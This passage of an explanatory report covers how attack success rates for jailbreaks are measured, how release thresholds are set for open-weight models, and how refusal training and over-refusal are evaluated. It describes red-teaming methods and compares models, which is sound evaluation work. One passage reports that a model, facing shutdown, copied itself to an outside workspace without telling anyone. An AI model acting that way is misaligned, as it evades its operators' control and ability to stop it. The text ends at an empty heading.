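Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors enter the ASR. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge detects, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. On average,

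$$\text{measured ASR}=t\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) is 1%, and the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured ASR is then 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from false alarms. When successes are rare, false alarms distort the ASR much more than missed successes do, because there are far more failed attacks than successful ones.

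A developer who knows $t$ and $f$ can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\text{measured ASR}-f}{t-f}$$

But this correction is unreliable when the ASR is low. If the developer believes $f$ is 4% when it is actually 5%, the corrected ASR is 2.2% instead of 1%. Having people read every flagged answer is simpler, and at 5.9% of 2,000 attempts, that is about 117 answers. They should also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

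The judge may also make different errors on different models. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected ASR is nevertheless 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly missed successes on the second. The same thing could happen when a developer compares a model before and after a round of refusal training. If the new version refuses in a different style, the judge may misclassify its responses more or less often, which would change the ASR even if the true success rate stayed the same. Developers therefore need to repeat the human check after each round.

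### Repeated tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
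|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

Someone who has the weights can repeat a request as often as their hardware allows, so the attack success rate for a single try is a poor measure of what they could get with repeated tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests, 50 times each, to a Llama 2 model from 2023 without using a jailbreak. At a setting that made the answers very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that allowed jailbreaks about the same number of tries, the best of 17 methods reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent power of a sophisticated jailbreak can come from trying many times.

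When success rates differ between requests, using the *average* rate as $p$ in the formula can badly overstate how many requests will succeed after repeated tries. For example, if 100 requests each have a 1% chance of success per try, about 63 of them will succeed at least once when each is tried 100 times. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only one request will ever succeed.

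*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ tries is then

$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

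where $B$ is the beta function, a standard function found in statistical software. The average chance per try is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and for a given average, smaller parameters mean more uneven requests. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=99$ the average is 1%, and about 50% of requests succeed within 100 tries. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=9.9$ the average is also 1%, but the share falls to about 22%.

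Success rates can vary even more among real requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a large share of requests never succeeded in 100 tries, so it added a separate group of requests with no chance of success to the beta curve. The curve still fitted the remaining requests badly, because some succeeded on nearly every try and others only rarely. A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by repeating each request, say, 100 times and counting how many succeed at least once.

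The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction, because an attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first. PRISM Eval's automated adjustments showed this in the MLCommons trial. Resending the same prompt 100 times doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who adapts.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tries, even if the model never complies. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on many samples went from the highest ASR to the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting it as a success.

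### Sampling error

The requests in a test are a sample of all the requests that people might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different ASR. A confidence interval shows roughly how different. For low rates the Wilson interval works better than the textbook "plus or minus" formula, which can produce limits below zero. With $\hat p$ for the measured rate, $n$ for the number of attempts and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

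$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

In the human labels from Wan and colleagues, 26 of 520 attacks on Llama-3 succeeded, a rate of 5% (Wilson interval about 3.4% to 7.2%). Twenty-two attacks on Llama-2 succeeded (about 2.8% to 6.3%). The intervals overlap heavily, so these results are not good evidence that either model is safer.

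The interval doesn't account for errors by the judge. On the same Llama-3 answers, the HarmBench classifier gave 1.9% and OpenAI Moderation gave 7.7%, both outside the interval.

If no attack succeeds, there is a handy shortcut. The chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for a small $p$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 95% confidence, then, the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is where the earlier limits for 50 and 300 failed attacks come from, and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000. A developer who wants to show that the ASR is below a very low release threshold needs a correspondingly large test.

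A test in which no attack succeeds is weaker evidence when the attempts are related. Suppose the developer fills the 2,000-attempt grid by wording each of 400 basic requests in five ways, and no attack succeeds. If the five versions succeed or fail independently, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 3/400, or 0.75%. The correct limit is probably somewhere between the two. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that nobody tried.

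### When two rates can be compared

Developers and customers usually want to compare the ASRs of two models, two versions of one model or two attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such a comparison. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of it. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a problem that even a huge trial would not fix.

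One paper reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an established one. It generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and chose the most promising, but generated only one with the established method. The 89% is therefore close to the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, which tends to be high even for a weak attack.

The second condition can fail because of the requests as well as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the set's political activities category, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy that the category was based on. Answering such requests is helpful but raises a model's ASR, so a developer who trains the model to refuse them will lower the ASR while making the model worse.

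### What to report

Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state their criterion for harm, the judge's version, prompt and cutoff, and how well the judge agreed with a human-labelled sample. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's error rates broken down by model and by attack. These items, plus the number of tries and the sampling error, make a fairly short list. The entries on the right are invented examples for one cell of the grid.

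| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact weights for release, with no added filters |
| Requests | 50 different fraud requests, none of them in the training data |
| Attempt | One conversation of up to ten messages from an adaptive attacker |
| Tries | One per request |
| Success | Text that a scammer could use with little editing |
| Judge | A named language model and version, the full prompt, and a cutoff of 3 out of 5 |
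| Human check | A fraud specialist read all 5 flagged conversations and 20 of the other 45, confirmed 2 successes and found none that the judge had missed |
| Result | 2 of 50, or 4%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 13.5% |

The developer should also keep the verdict and score for every try. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct a flawed comparison because the original researchers hadn't recorded enough detail. With a complete record, another researcher can apply a different cutoff or number of tries without running the attacks again. The developer can share the scores without publishing the harmful answers.

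## Setting the threshold a release must meet

A release threshold is the highest attack success rate (ASR) a developer will accept when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The same model can pass or fail depending on the rule the developer uses. A rule of "below 5%" could apply to the average over all attempts, to each harm category separately, or to the highest rate consistent with the results. Some developers compare the model with others instead of using a number.

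### One ceiling or eight

A single ceiling on the overall ASR is the simplest rule, and it makes progress easy to follow from one round of training to the next. The trouble is that an average can hide a bad failure. Suppose a developer tests eight harm categories equally. Seven have an ASR of 1% and the eighth has an ASR of 20%. The average is

$$\frac{7\times 1\%+20\%}{8}\approx 3.4\%$$

The model comfortably meets a 5% ceiling on the average attack success rate, although one in five attacks succeeds in the eighth category. If the other seven were at zero, the eighth could reach 40% before the average went above 5%. The developer could also lower the average to about 2.2% without improving the model, by adding eight easy categories at 1% each.

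Real results also vary by harm category. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 15 categories. On average, Beam answered about 11% of harmful requests without refusing or redirecting the user to something safer. This failure rate was 4% for adult sexual content and 16.7% for biological weapons, the highest of the 15. These figures overstate how often Beam gave harmful help, because an answer counts as a failure even if it leaves out the dangerous details. Under a 15% ceiling, Beam would pass on its average but fail on biological weapons.

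Setting a ceiling for each category prevents this and lets the developer be stricter where the harm is worse. With the severity tiers described earlier, the developer might allow an attack success rate of 1% in tier 1, 3% in tier 2 and 5% in tier 3. A model can meet a category's ceiling and still be weak against one style of attack, so the developer may also want ceilings for individual cells of the grid. Each extra ceiling requires enough attempts to measure the success rate reliably.

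### The measured rate or its upper limit

A model that resists all 50 attacks in a test has a measured attack success rate (ASR) of zero, which meets any ceiling. A model with a true ASR of 2% would do this about 36% of the time. If the rule covers only the measured rate, a developer is more likely to get a bad model through with a small test than with a large one.

A stricter rule requires the upper 95% confidence limit to be below the ceiling. By the 3/n rule, meeting a 1% ceiling then takes about 300 independent attempts per category with no successes, or 2,400 across eight categories. The 2,000-attempt grid has only 250 per category, so a true rate of 1.2% would remain plausible even if every attack failed.

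A release can still pass with one or two successful attacks, but the developer then needs a larger test to show that the attack success rate is under the same ceiling. The table gives the approximate number of attempts needed per category, rounded up.

| Ceiling | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 3% | 100 | 160 | 210 |
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |

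The developer should choose the number of attempts before testing begins. If it keeps adding attempts until the result falls below the ceiling, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

This rule can also block good models. Suppose the true ASR is 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the ceiling. The chance of no successes in 300 attempts is 74% in one category, but only about 9% in all eight. With 1,000 attempts per category, the developer could allow up to four successes in each and still keep the upper limit below 1%. The same model would then pass in all eight categories about 97% of the time. So a developer who wants a strict threshold that rarely rejects good models needs a large test.

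*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a policy for deciding whether to develop, release or use a model, takes a less mechanical approach, calling for safety margins that depend on how uncertain the results are.

### No worse than which model?

A developer can avoid setting a fixed threshold by requiring the new model to be no worse than its predecessor or comparable published models. If the developer tests the models with the same requests, attackers and judge, an unusually easy or hard test affects them all. The rule also fits the concept of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with available models. Withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable one that refuses less.

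Comparing two models' averages can hide poor results in individual categories, just as a ceiling on the average can. In Reflection AI's tests, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused or redirected more harmful requests than GLM-5.2 in 13 of the 15 categories. It did worse on privacy and on cyberattacks, where the share it refused or redirected fell from 71.7% to 65.2%, though some of that drop may be chance.

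The result also depends on which models the developer picks for comparison. Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons, far more than DeepSeek V4 Flash (24.4%), a little more than the larger gpt-oss model (78.1%) and a little less than Meta's Muse Glimmer (87.4%). Beam has no predecessor to compare with because it is Reflection AI's first open-weight model.

A rule that the new model be "no worse" than the old one must also specify what has to be proved. Suppose the old model fails in 3 of 300 attempts and the new one in 6 of 300. The measured rate has doubled, but a difference that small could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 1% to 2%, the developer would need about 1,800 attempts on each model. If the developer publishes unless the test proves that the new model is worse, it will nearly always publish after a small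 test. A better rule is to publish only if the upper confidence limit on the increase is below a stated margin, such as half a percentage point.

Outside evaluators can make these comparisons more credible. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese open-weight models against American ones. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST reported that the company's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the US models included gpt-oss, so the gap probably wasn't just between hosted and open-weight models.

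In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent each model 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. This is fairer than using one jailbreak for all models, since a jailbreak that works on one may not work on another. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. GLM-5.2 could therefore have met a release threshold that only limited how often it complied with direct requests about cyberattacks.

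The CAISI comparison is less suitable for judging refusal training alone, because the hosted American models ran with the outside filters they use when serving the public, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. CAISI tried only prompts and did not tamper with the model, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

A more basic problem with comparing a release to existing models is that the standard changes as new models come out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and was then the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a month later, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.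 The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than many real ones. Still, a developer whose rule was "no more dangerous than the best published model" could allow much more after Kimi K3's weights came out than a few weeks before. A series of releases could each follow this rule and together increase risk by a large amount.

### Capability thresholds

In this report, a release threshold is a limit on how often a model gives forbidden help. A capability threshold is based on how dangerous that help could be. When a model's abilities reach it, the developer's policy requires more safeguards, even if the model reliably refuses.

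A weak model that answers every request about nerve agents with useless chemistry would fail any sensible release threshold, even though it is far below the capability threshold. An expert-level model that refuses 999 requests in 1,000 could pass the release threshold and be well above the capability threshold. A company hosting the expert model might reasonably rely on filters and account monitoring as well as refusals. For open weights, a low ASR can't make up for crossing a capability threshold, because people can remove the refusals and keep the ability.

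OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate sections on capability thresholds and on whether safeguards are sufficient. It defines High and Critical capability levels, and OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below High. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a system that reaches High before deploying it.

Refusals can hide ability, as they did when the released gpt-oss model scored zero on biology questions. Reflection AI therefore calculated Beam's accuracy on one set of advanced biology questions with refusals (37.9%) and without them (39.8%), and found that refusals hid little on that test. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the hosted American models with the external filters switched off, but the refusals that the developers had trained into the models were still active.

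CAISI combines results from many tests into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1). CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could set a capability threshold on such a scale, but it would still have to decide what score is too dangerous.

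### Reflection AI's Open Safety Framework

Reflection AI assessed Beam under its own Open Safety Framework, which covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its report describes two ratings, Limited and Critical. A Limited model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and doesn't materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it contributes decisively to, for example, a severe attack on infrastructure that nobody could have carried out with an already published model or a leading model that lacked robust safeguards.

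The ratings are defined differently for loss of control. A Limited rating requires that people can still monitor the model, evaluate it before release and intervene in what it does. A model may be Critical if it resists correction so strongly that its operators can no longer reliably steer or stop it.

Beam got a Limited rating in all four areas. The table gives some of the evidence.

| Area | Evidence |
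|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 models |
| Chemical weapons | 62.4% on a multiple-choice test, where the models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2% |
| Cyberattacks | Average success of 43% to 60% on types of individual task, but none of the long attack scenarios completed |
| Loss of control | No resistance to shutdown, but attempts to keep running without permission in about three audits in ten |

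Whether a model passes on biology can depend on what it is compared with. Specialists' median score on questions matched to their own fields was below 31%, and all 13 models beat that. A threshold set at the specialists' median would have ruled out every model. Reflection AI instead compared Beam with other open-weight models, four of which scored within about a point of it. The questions tested knowledge, and someone who knows the answers may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

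Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten spent five hours using Beam to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and ten did the same with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small to establish that. Even if all ten Beam users had scored zero, the true share of novices who could score above zero might be as high as 26%. The company acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and says the trial was only one input to its decision.

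The loss-of-control rating depends heavily on what "material" means, and the definition gives no numerical threshold. All of Beam's attempts to keep running came from one of three scenarios, which implies that it did this in most runs of that scenario. When Beam learned that a permanent shutdown would interrupt its work, it began copying itself to an outside workspace without telling anyone. Before doing so, it usually wrote in its reasoning that this was against the rules. Reflection AI still chose Limited, partly because Beam's aim seemed to be finishing the task rather than preserving itself. Another evaluator could disagree based on the same audits.

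Refusals play a small part in the framework. The company counted them as evidence on biological weapons, along with knowledge, skill with tools and the trial. It also considers real-world barriers to misuse and the availability of similar models. It used its broader refusal tests for release decisions outside the framework.

### Why so few developers publish a number

Numerical ASR ceilings are hard to find in developers' public documents. Reflection AI gives none for Beam. Its prompt injection tables colour rates below 1% green, rates from 1% to just under 15% yellow and rates of 15% or more red, but it says the colours are only a visual aid. Meta's *Our Open Source Approach* (2025) defines risk thresholds by how far a model would help someone carry out particular threat scenarios. Meta's more recent policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, concentrates on catastrophic risks in much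 the same areas as Reflection AI's. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no safeguard benchmark results for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had no figure from the developer to compare with a ceiling.

In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that each developer uses its own judgement to decide whether to publish weights, without shared standards. They think OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models may seem sensible but relies on a baseline that keeps changing.

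The best argument for a fixed number is that it commits the developer before the results are in. On 6 October 2026, Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported that final red-teaming of Beam was still going on and that Reflection AI planned to publish the weights later that month. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release ten days later. There is no sign that the company ignored a bad result, but any developer with a launch date and no agreed limit will be tempted to decide that the latest ASR is acceptable. Publishing a limit lets customers and regulators see whether the developer kept to it.

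The main argument against a fixed number is that developers will tune the model to the test. They can train on requests like those in the test, hire weaker attackers or repeat the test until the model passes. A model with a true ASR of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a successful attack. If the developer runs ten such tests with fresh requests, without improving the model, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%.

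A threshold also means little without a specified test. In one of Reflection AI's tests, Beam was given a fixed choice about whether to take a harmful action and never took it. In another, where a simulated user could adapt and keep pushing, it complied in 14.5% of cases. A 5% ceiling would therefore allow release based on the first test but not the second. Attackers also improve, so next year's red team may get a higher ASR from an equally safe model.

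A single attack success rate (ASR) across all categories doesn't reflect severity, because a successful attack about nerve agents counts the same as one about song lyrics. ASR also doesn't measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero.

Most of these objections are to careless use of a numerical threshold. A developer can set stricter ceilings for worse harms, apply them to the upper confidence limit of the ASR, and require a minimum rate of helpful answers to harmless requests. An outside group can keep the test requests secret and limit how often the developer retests. The developer can also change the attacks each year if it runs the old model through the new test to keep the results comparable. All this costs money, and a developer may not want to publish a promise that could delay a launch. But without some limit set in advance, outsiders have little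 way to tell whether the ASR affected the decision to release.

How strict the rules should be also depends on a model's capability. Özcan and colleagues want stricter conditions for more advanced models and perhaps, in the riskiest fields, access only for verified users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Under such a scheme, a low ASR might be enough to justify releasing a weak model. For a model near a dangerous capability threshold, the developer would also have to show what happens after someone removes the refusals.

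## Training refusals and retesting until the threshold is met

A developer whose model misses the release threshold trains it further and tests it again. The red-teamers hand over the attacks that worked, and someone writes the answers the model should have given, often with help from another language model. The developer adds these examples to the training data, trains several new versions, benchmarks them and gives the most promising one to the red team. This process can repeat for many rounds.

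After refusal training and retesting, models refuse more harmful requests, but they often refuse more harmless ones too. The measured attack success rate (ASR) can also fall much faster than the true rate.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft published an early account of the process in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). Phi-3 is a family of small open-weight models released in April 2024. Microsoft called its method a "break-fix" cycle and divided it into five stages.

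To build the training data, the safety team took public datasets, improved them by having GPT-4 write new answers, and added examples aimed at weaknesses the red team had found. It then trained the models on a mix of safety and ordinary examples, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Next, it ran safety and quality benchmarks on versions trained with different data mixtures and chose which to send to the red team. The red team attacked those versions, and the safety team used the red team's findings and the benchmark results to decide what to fix next.

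The red team worked independently and took its harm categories from a company-wide standard, so its categories didn't necessarily match those in the training data. This gave the red team a chance to find problems the safety team hadn't thought of.

The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. The low-skilled attacker asked directly for harmful content, while the intermediate one disguised the request or used a publicly known jailbreak. Both tried single prompts and conversations of five or eight turns. GPT-4 played the low-skilled attacker in conversations. People conducted the intermediate attacker's conversations by hand and also checked the automated scores.

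After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to prompts the red team had used. Microsoft cautions that the failure rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the red team wrote the prompts to cause failures. The 75% reduction may also overstate the improvement, since the red team's findings helped shape the training data and the models may have learned to resist those attacks in particular. Another test used GPT-4 to try to talk the finished models out of their safety training, and they produced at least slightly harmful content in 11% to 12% of cases.

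### How Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse

In a more recent example, Reflection AI trained two models from the same pretrained model, according to its November 2026 technical report on Beam. The first specialised in coding, reasoning and tool use. The second, the safety teacher, learned which requests to refuse. The company then trained the final model to imitate both.

Reflection AI made examples for supervised fine-tuning by giving a language model its written safety policy along with a request, and having the model produce several answers with the reasoning behind each. An automated judge discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer read like a recital of the policy. The safety teacher then trained on the results without seeing the policy, so that it would learn to apply the principles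 unprompted. This suits an open-weight model because whoever runs it can leave the policy out of its instructions.

In examples with several turns, the company trained the model only on the last answer, so earlier answers could break the policy. The model learned to refuse the next harmful request even after it had broken the policy. This also helps when an attacker writes the earlier answers and presents them as the model's.

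Like Microsoft, Reflection AI worked in rounds, and each new round's data included prompts that had caused harmful or overcautious answers in the previous one. Safety examples still made up only 1.6% of the final dataset for this stage.

The company then trained the safety teacher with reinforcement learning. An automated judge rewarded it for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones or redirecting the user to something safer. For jailbreaks, the judge also received the attacker's underlying aim, which makes it easier to recognise a harmful answer to a request written in code or hidden among innocent questions. The company left out tasks the model already handled reliably.

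During reinforcement learning, the rate at which the model refused or redirected harmful requests rose by 8.3%, but the rate at which it answered harmless ones fell by 10.5%. (These are relative changes, so a rate of 80% that rises by 8.3% becomes about 87%.) Both changes may be partly due to the training mixture, which contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one. When the company merged the two teachers into the final model, the rate for harmful requests fell by 4.4% and the rate for harmless ones rose by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the final model refused or redirected about 3.5% more harmful requests than before reinforcement learning and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. Testing only the safety teacher would therefore have given misleading results for the released model.

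In an early experiment, Reflection AI increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing its training data. Over-refusal fell by nearly half, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by about 3%. A larger model may be better at distinguishing dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

Two outside companies, Handshake and Mercor, spent 1,500 hours red-teaming versions of the safety teacher and the final model. They covered 13 harm categories, from biological weapons to copyright. Reflection AI's staff made more than 2,000 further attempts over 96 hours, using 19 families of attack. For child sexual exploitation, the law limited testers to certain kinds of text. Reflection AI added failures from the earlier outside rounds to the training data.

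The company's benchmark covers fraud and hate speech, but neither is on the list of categories for the 1,500 hours of human testing. A high score in those categories is therefore backed by less human testing than readers might assume from the total hours.

### Beam's results

The benchmark contains 100 conversations for each of 15 harm categories. In each category, 60 are single requests, and the other 40 average three turns and include at least one harmful request. People wrote all the conversations, and in about half the user tries to get around the model's refusals. Reflection AI ran each conversation three times.

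The requests have four levels of harm. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Example | Desired response | How often Beam gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | How can I recognise a scam email? | Answer | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but permissible | Write a sample scam email for our staff training | Answer | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with an unclear purpose or an innocent excuse | For my novel, write a bank email that would fool real customers | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
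| Clearly harmful | Help me trick pensioners into giving me their passwords | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

Overall, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Most of its errors were at the two middle levels, where reasonable people might disagree about the right response.

The next table shows the share of harmful requests that Beam, the larger gpt-oss model and Meta's Muse Glimmer each refused or redirected.

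| Category | Beam | gpt-oss-120b | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 83.3% | 78.1% | 87.4% |
| Chemical weapons | 86.2% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 87.8% | 80.1% | 91.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 88.9% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Violence | 88.8% | 82.0% | 84.8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 86.9% | 72.3% | 88.3% |
| Non-sexual harm to children | 87.5% | 83.6% | 88.5% |
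| Grooming and coercive control | 90.6% | 81.7% | 88.2% |
| Sex-related crimes | 91.0% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Adult sexual content | 96.0% | 90.1% | 71.4% |
| Fraud | 92.4% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Other illegal activities | 91.6% | 89.9% | 87.1% |
| Hate and harassment | 89.5% | 95.0% | 83.9% |
| Privacy | 87.8% | 87.4% | 86.9% |
| Copyright | 85.5% | 88.5% | 81.2% |

Beam's average is about three points higher than Muse Glimmer's, but half of that lead comes from adult sexual content. Muse Glimmer did better on biological and nuclear weapons, self-harm and harm to children, so a developer who ranks categories by severity could reasonably prefer its results. But each category had only 100 conversations, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

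The judge also adds uncertainty, because it disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 8.5% of 600 answers. That isn't much lower than Beam's 11.1% failure rate on harmful requests.

Reflection AI repeated the test on compressed versions of Beam, which need less memory, and got nearly the same results (88.5% and 89.7%). This check is useful for open weights because many people will download a compressed version. Access to web search slightly reduced refusals. Hostile instructions from whoever sets up the model, such as an order to ignore its safety training, seemed to reduce them more.

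### Over-refusal and how to measure it

Over-refusal often happens because a model has learned to react to alarming words. For instance, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. Testers check for this with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

XSTest, the best-known set, has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones, so a model that answers everything or refuses everything does badly on one of the two groups. OR-Bench applies the same idea with about 80,000 harmless requests that language models rewrote from harmful ones.

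Microsoft gave XSTest to its Phi-3 models and several competitors from the same period.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too, but how many more varied widely. Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe requests than Phi-3-medium but only a fifth as many safe ones. So a developer whose model has a high over-refusal rate can't assume that a low ASR requires it.

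XSTest no longer separates leading models because it is too easy, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists it as saturated. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, collected scores for six models, which ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 on XSTest but from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on XSTest but only 0.65 on HarmBench. To check whether another round of training has made a model overcautious, a developer needs harder requests, such as the sensitive but permissible ones that Beam answered only 70.8% of the time.

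Tests like these deliberately focus on difficult cases, so their refusal rates are higher than ordinary users will see. To estimate the everyday rate, Reflection AI gave Beam 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, while the larger gpt-oss model refused 4.3% and redirected 0.5%. Some of these refusals were probably correct, because the collection may still contain harmful prompts.

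Earlier refusal training treated each request as either safe or unsafe. To reduce over-refusal in GPT-5, a hosted model from 2025, OpenAI instead trained it to give the most helpful answer that stayed within its safety policy. If asked how a poison affects the body, such a model might explain the symptoms and treatment but leave out anything that would help a poisoner. OpenAI found that the model became safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that it was much more helpful.

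This approach complicates comparisons between models. Reflection AI's benchmark counts even partial answers to harmful requests as failures, so a model trained OpenAI's way could score worse than one that refuses outright, even if it gives users no more help in causing harm.

### Two candidates and a million requests

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model. Candidate A has an ASR of 6% and wrongly refuses 4% of harmless requests. Candidate B, which has had another round of training, has an ASR of 2% and wrongly refuses 15%. Users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and send each one only once.

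| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 60 | 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 39,960 | 149,850 |

B gives 40 fewer harmful answers but 109,890 more wrong refusals, or about 2,750 for each harmful answer it prevents. That might be worthwhile if the 40 answers were about nerve agents, but clearly not if they were song lyrics.

The result depends heavily on how many requests are harmful. If 100,000 of the million were harmful, B would prevent 4,000 harmful answers but add 99,000 wrong refusals, about 25 for each harmful answer prevented. A company that hosts a model can estimate the harmful share from its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has to guess, perhaps from a public collection of conversations like WildChat.

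The over-refusal rates also apply only to the kind of request they were measured on. If the developer measured 4% and 15% on harmless requests that look dangerous, it shouldn't apply them to requests for recipes. Suppose 50,000 of the harmless requests look dangerous and neither candidate refuses any of the others. A then makes 2,000 wrong refusals and B makes 7,500, so the number of extra wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented falls to about 138.

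Publishing the weights weakens the case for B further. The extra refusals behind its lower ASR mostly stop people who ask once and give up, since a determined attacker can keep trying or tamper with the model. Needless refusals also give legitimate users a reason to look for a copy someone has already modified.

### How retesting can mislead

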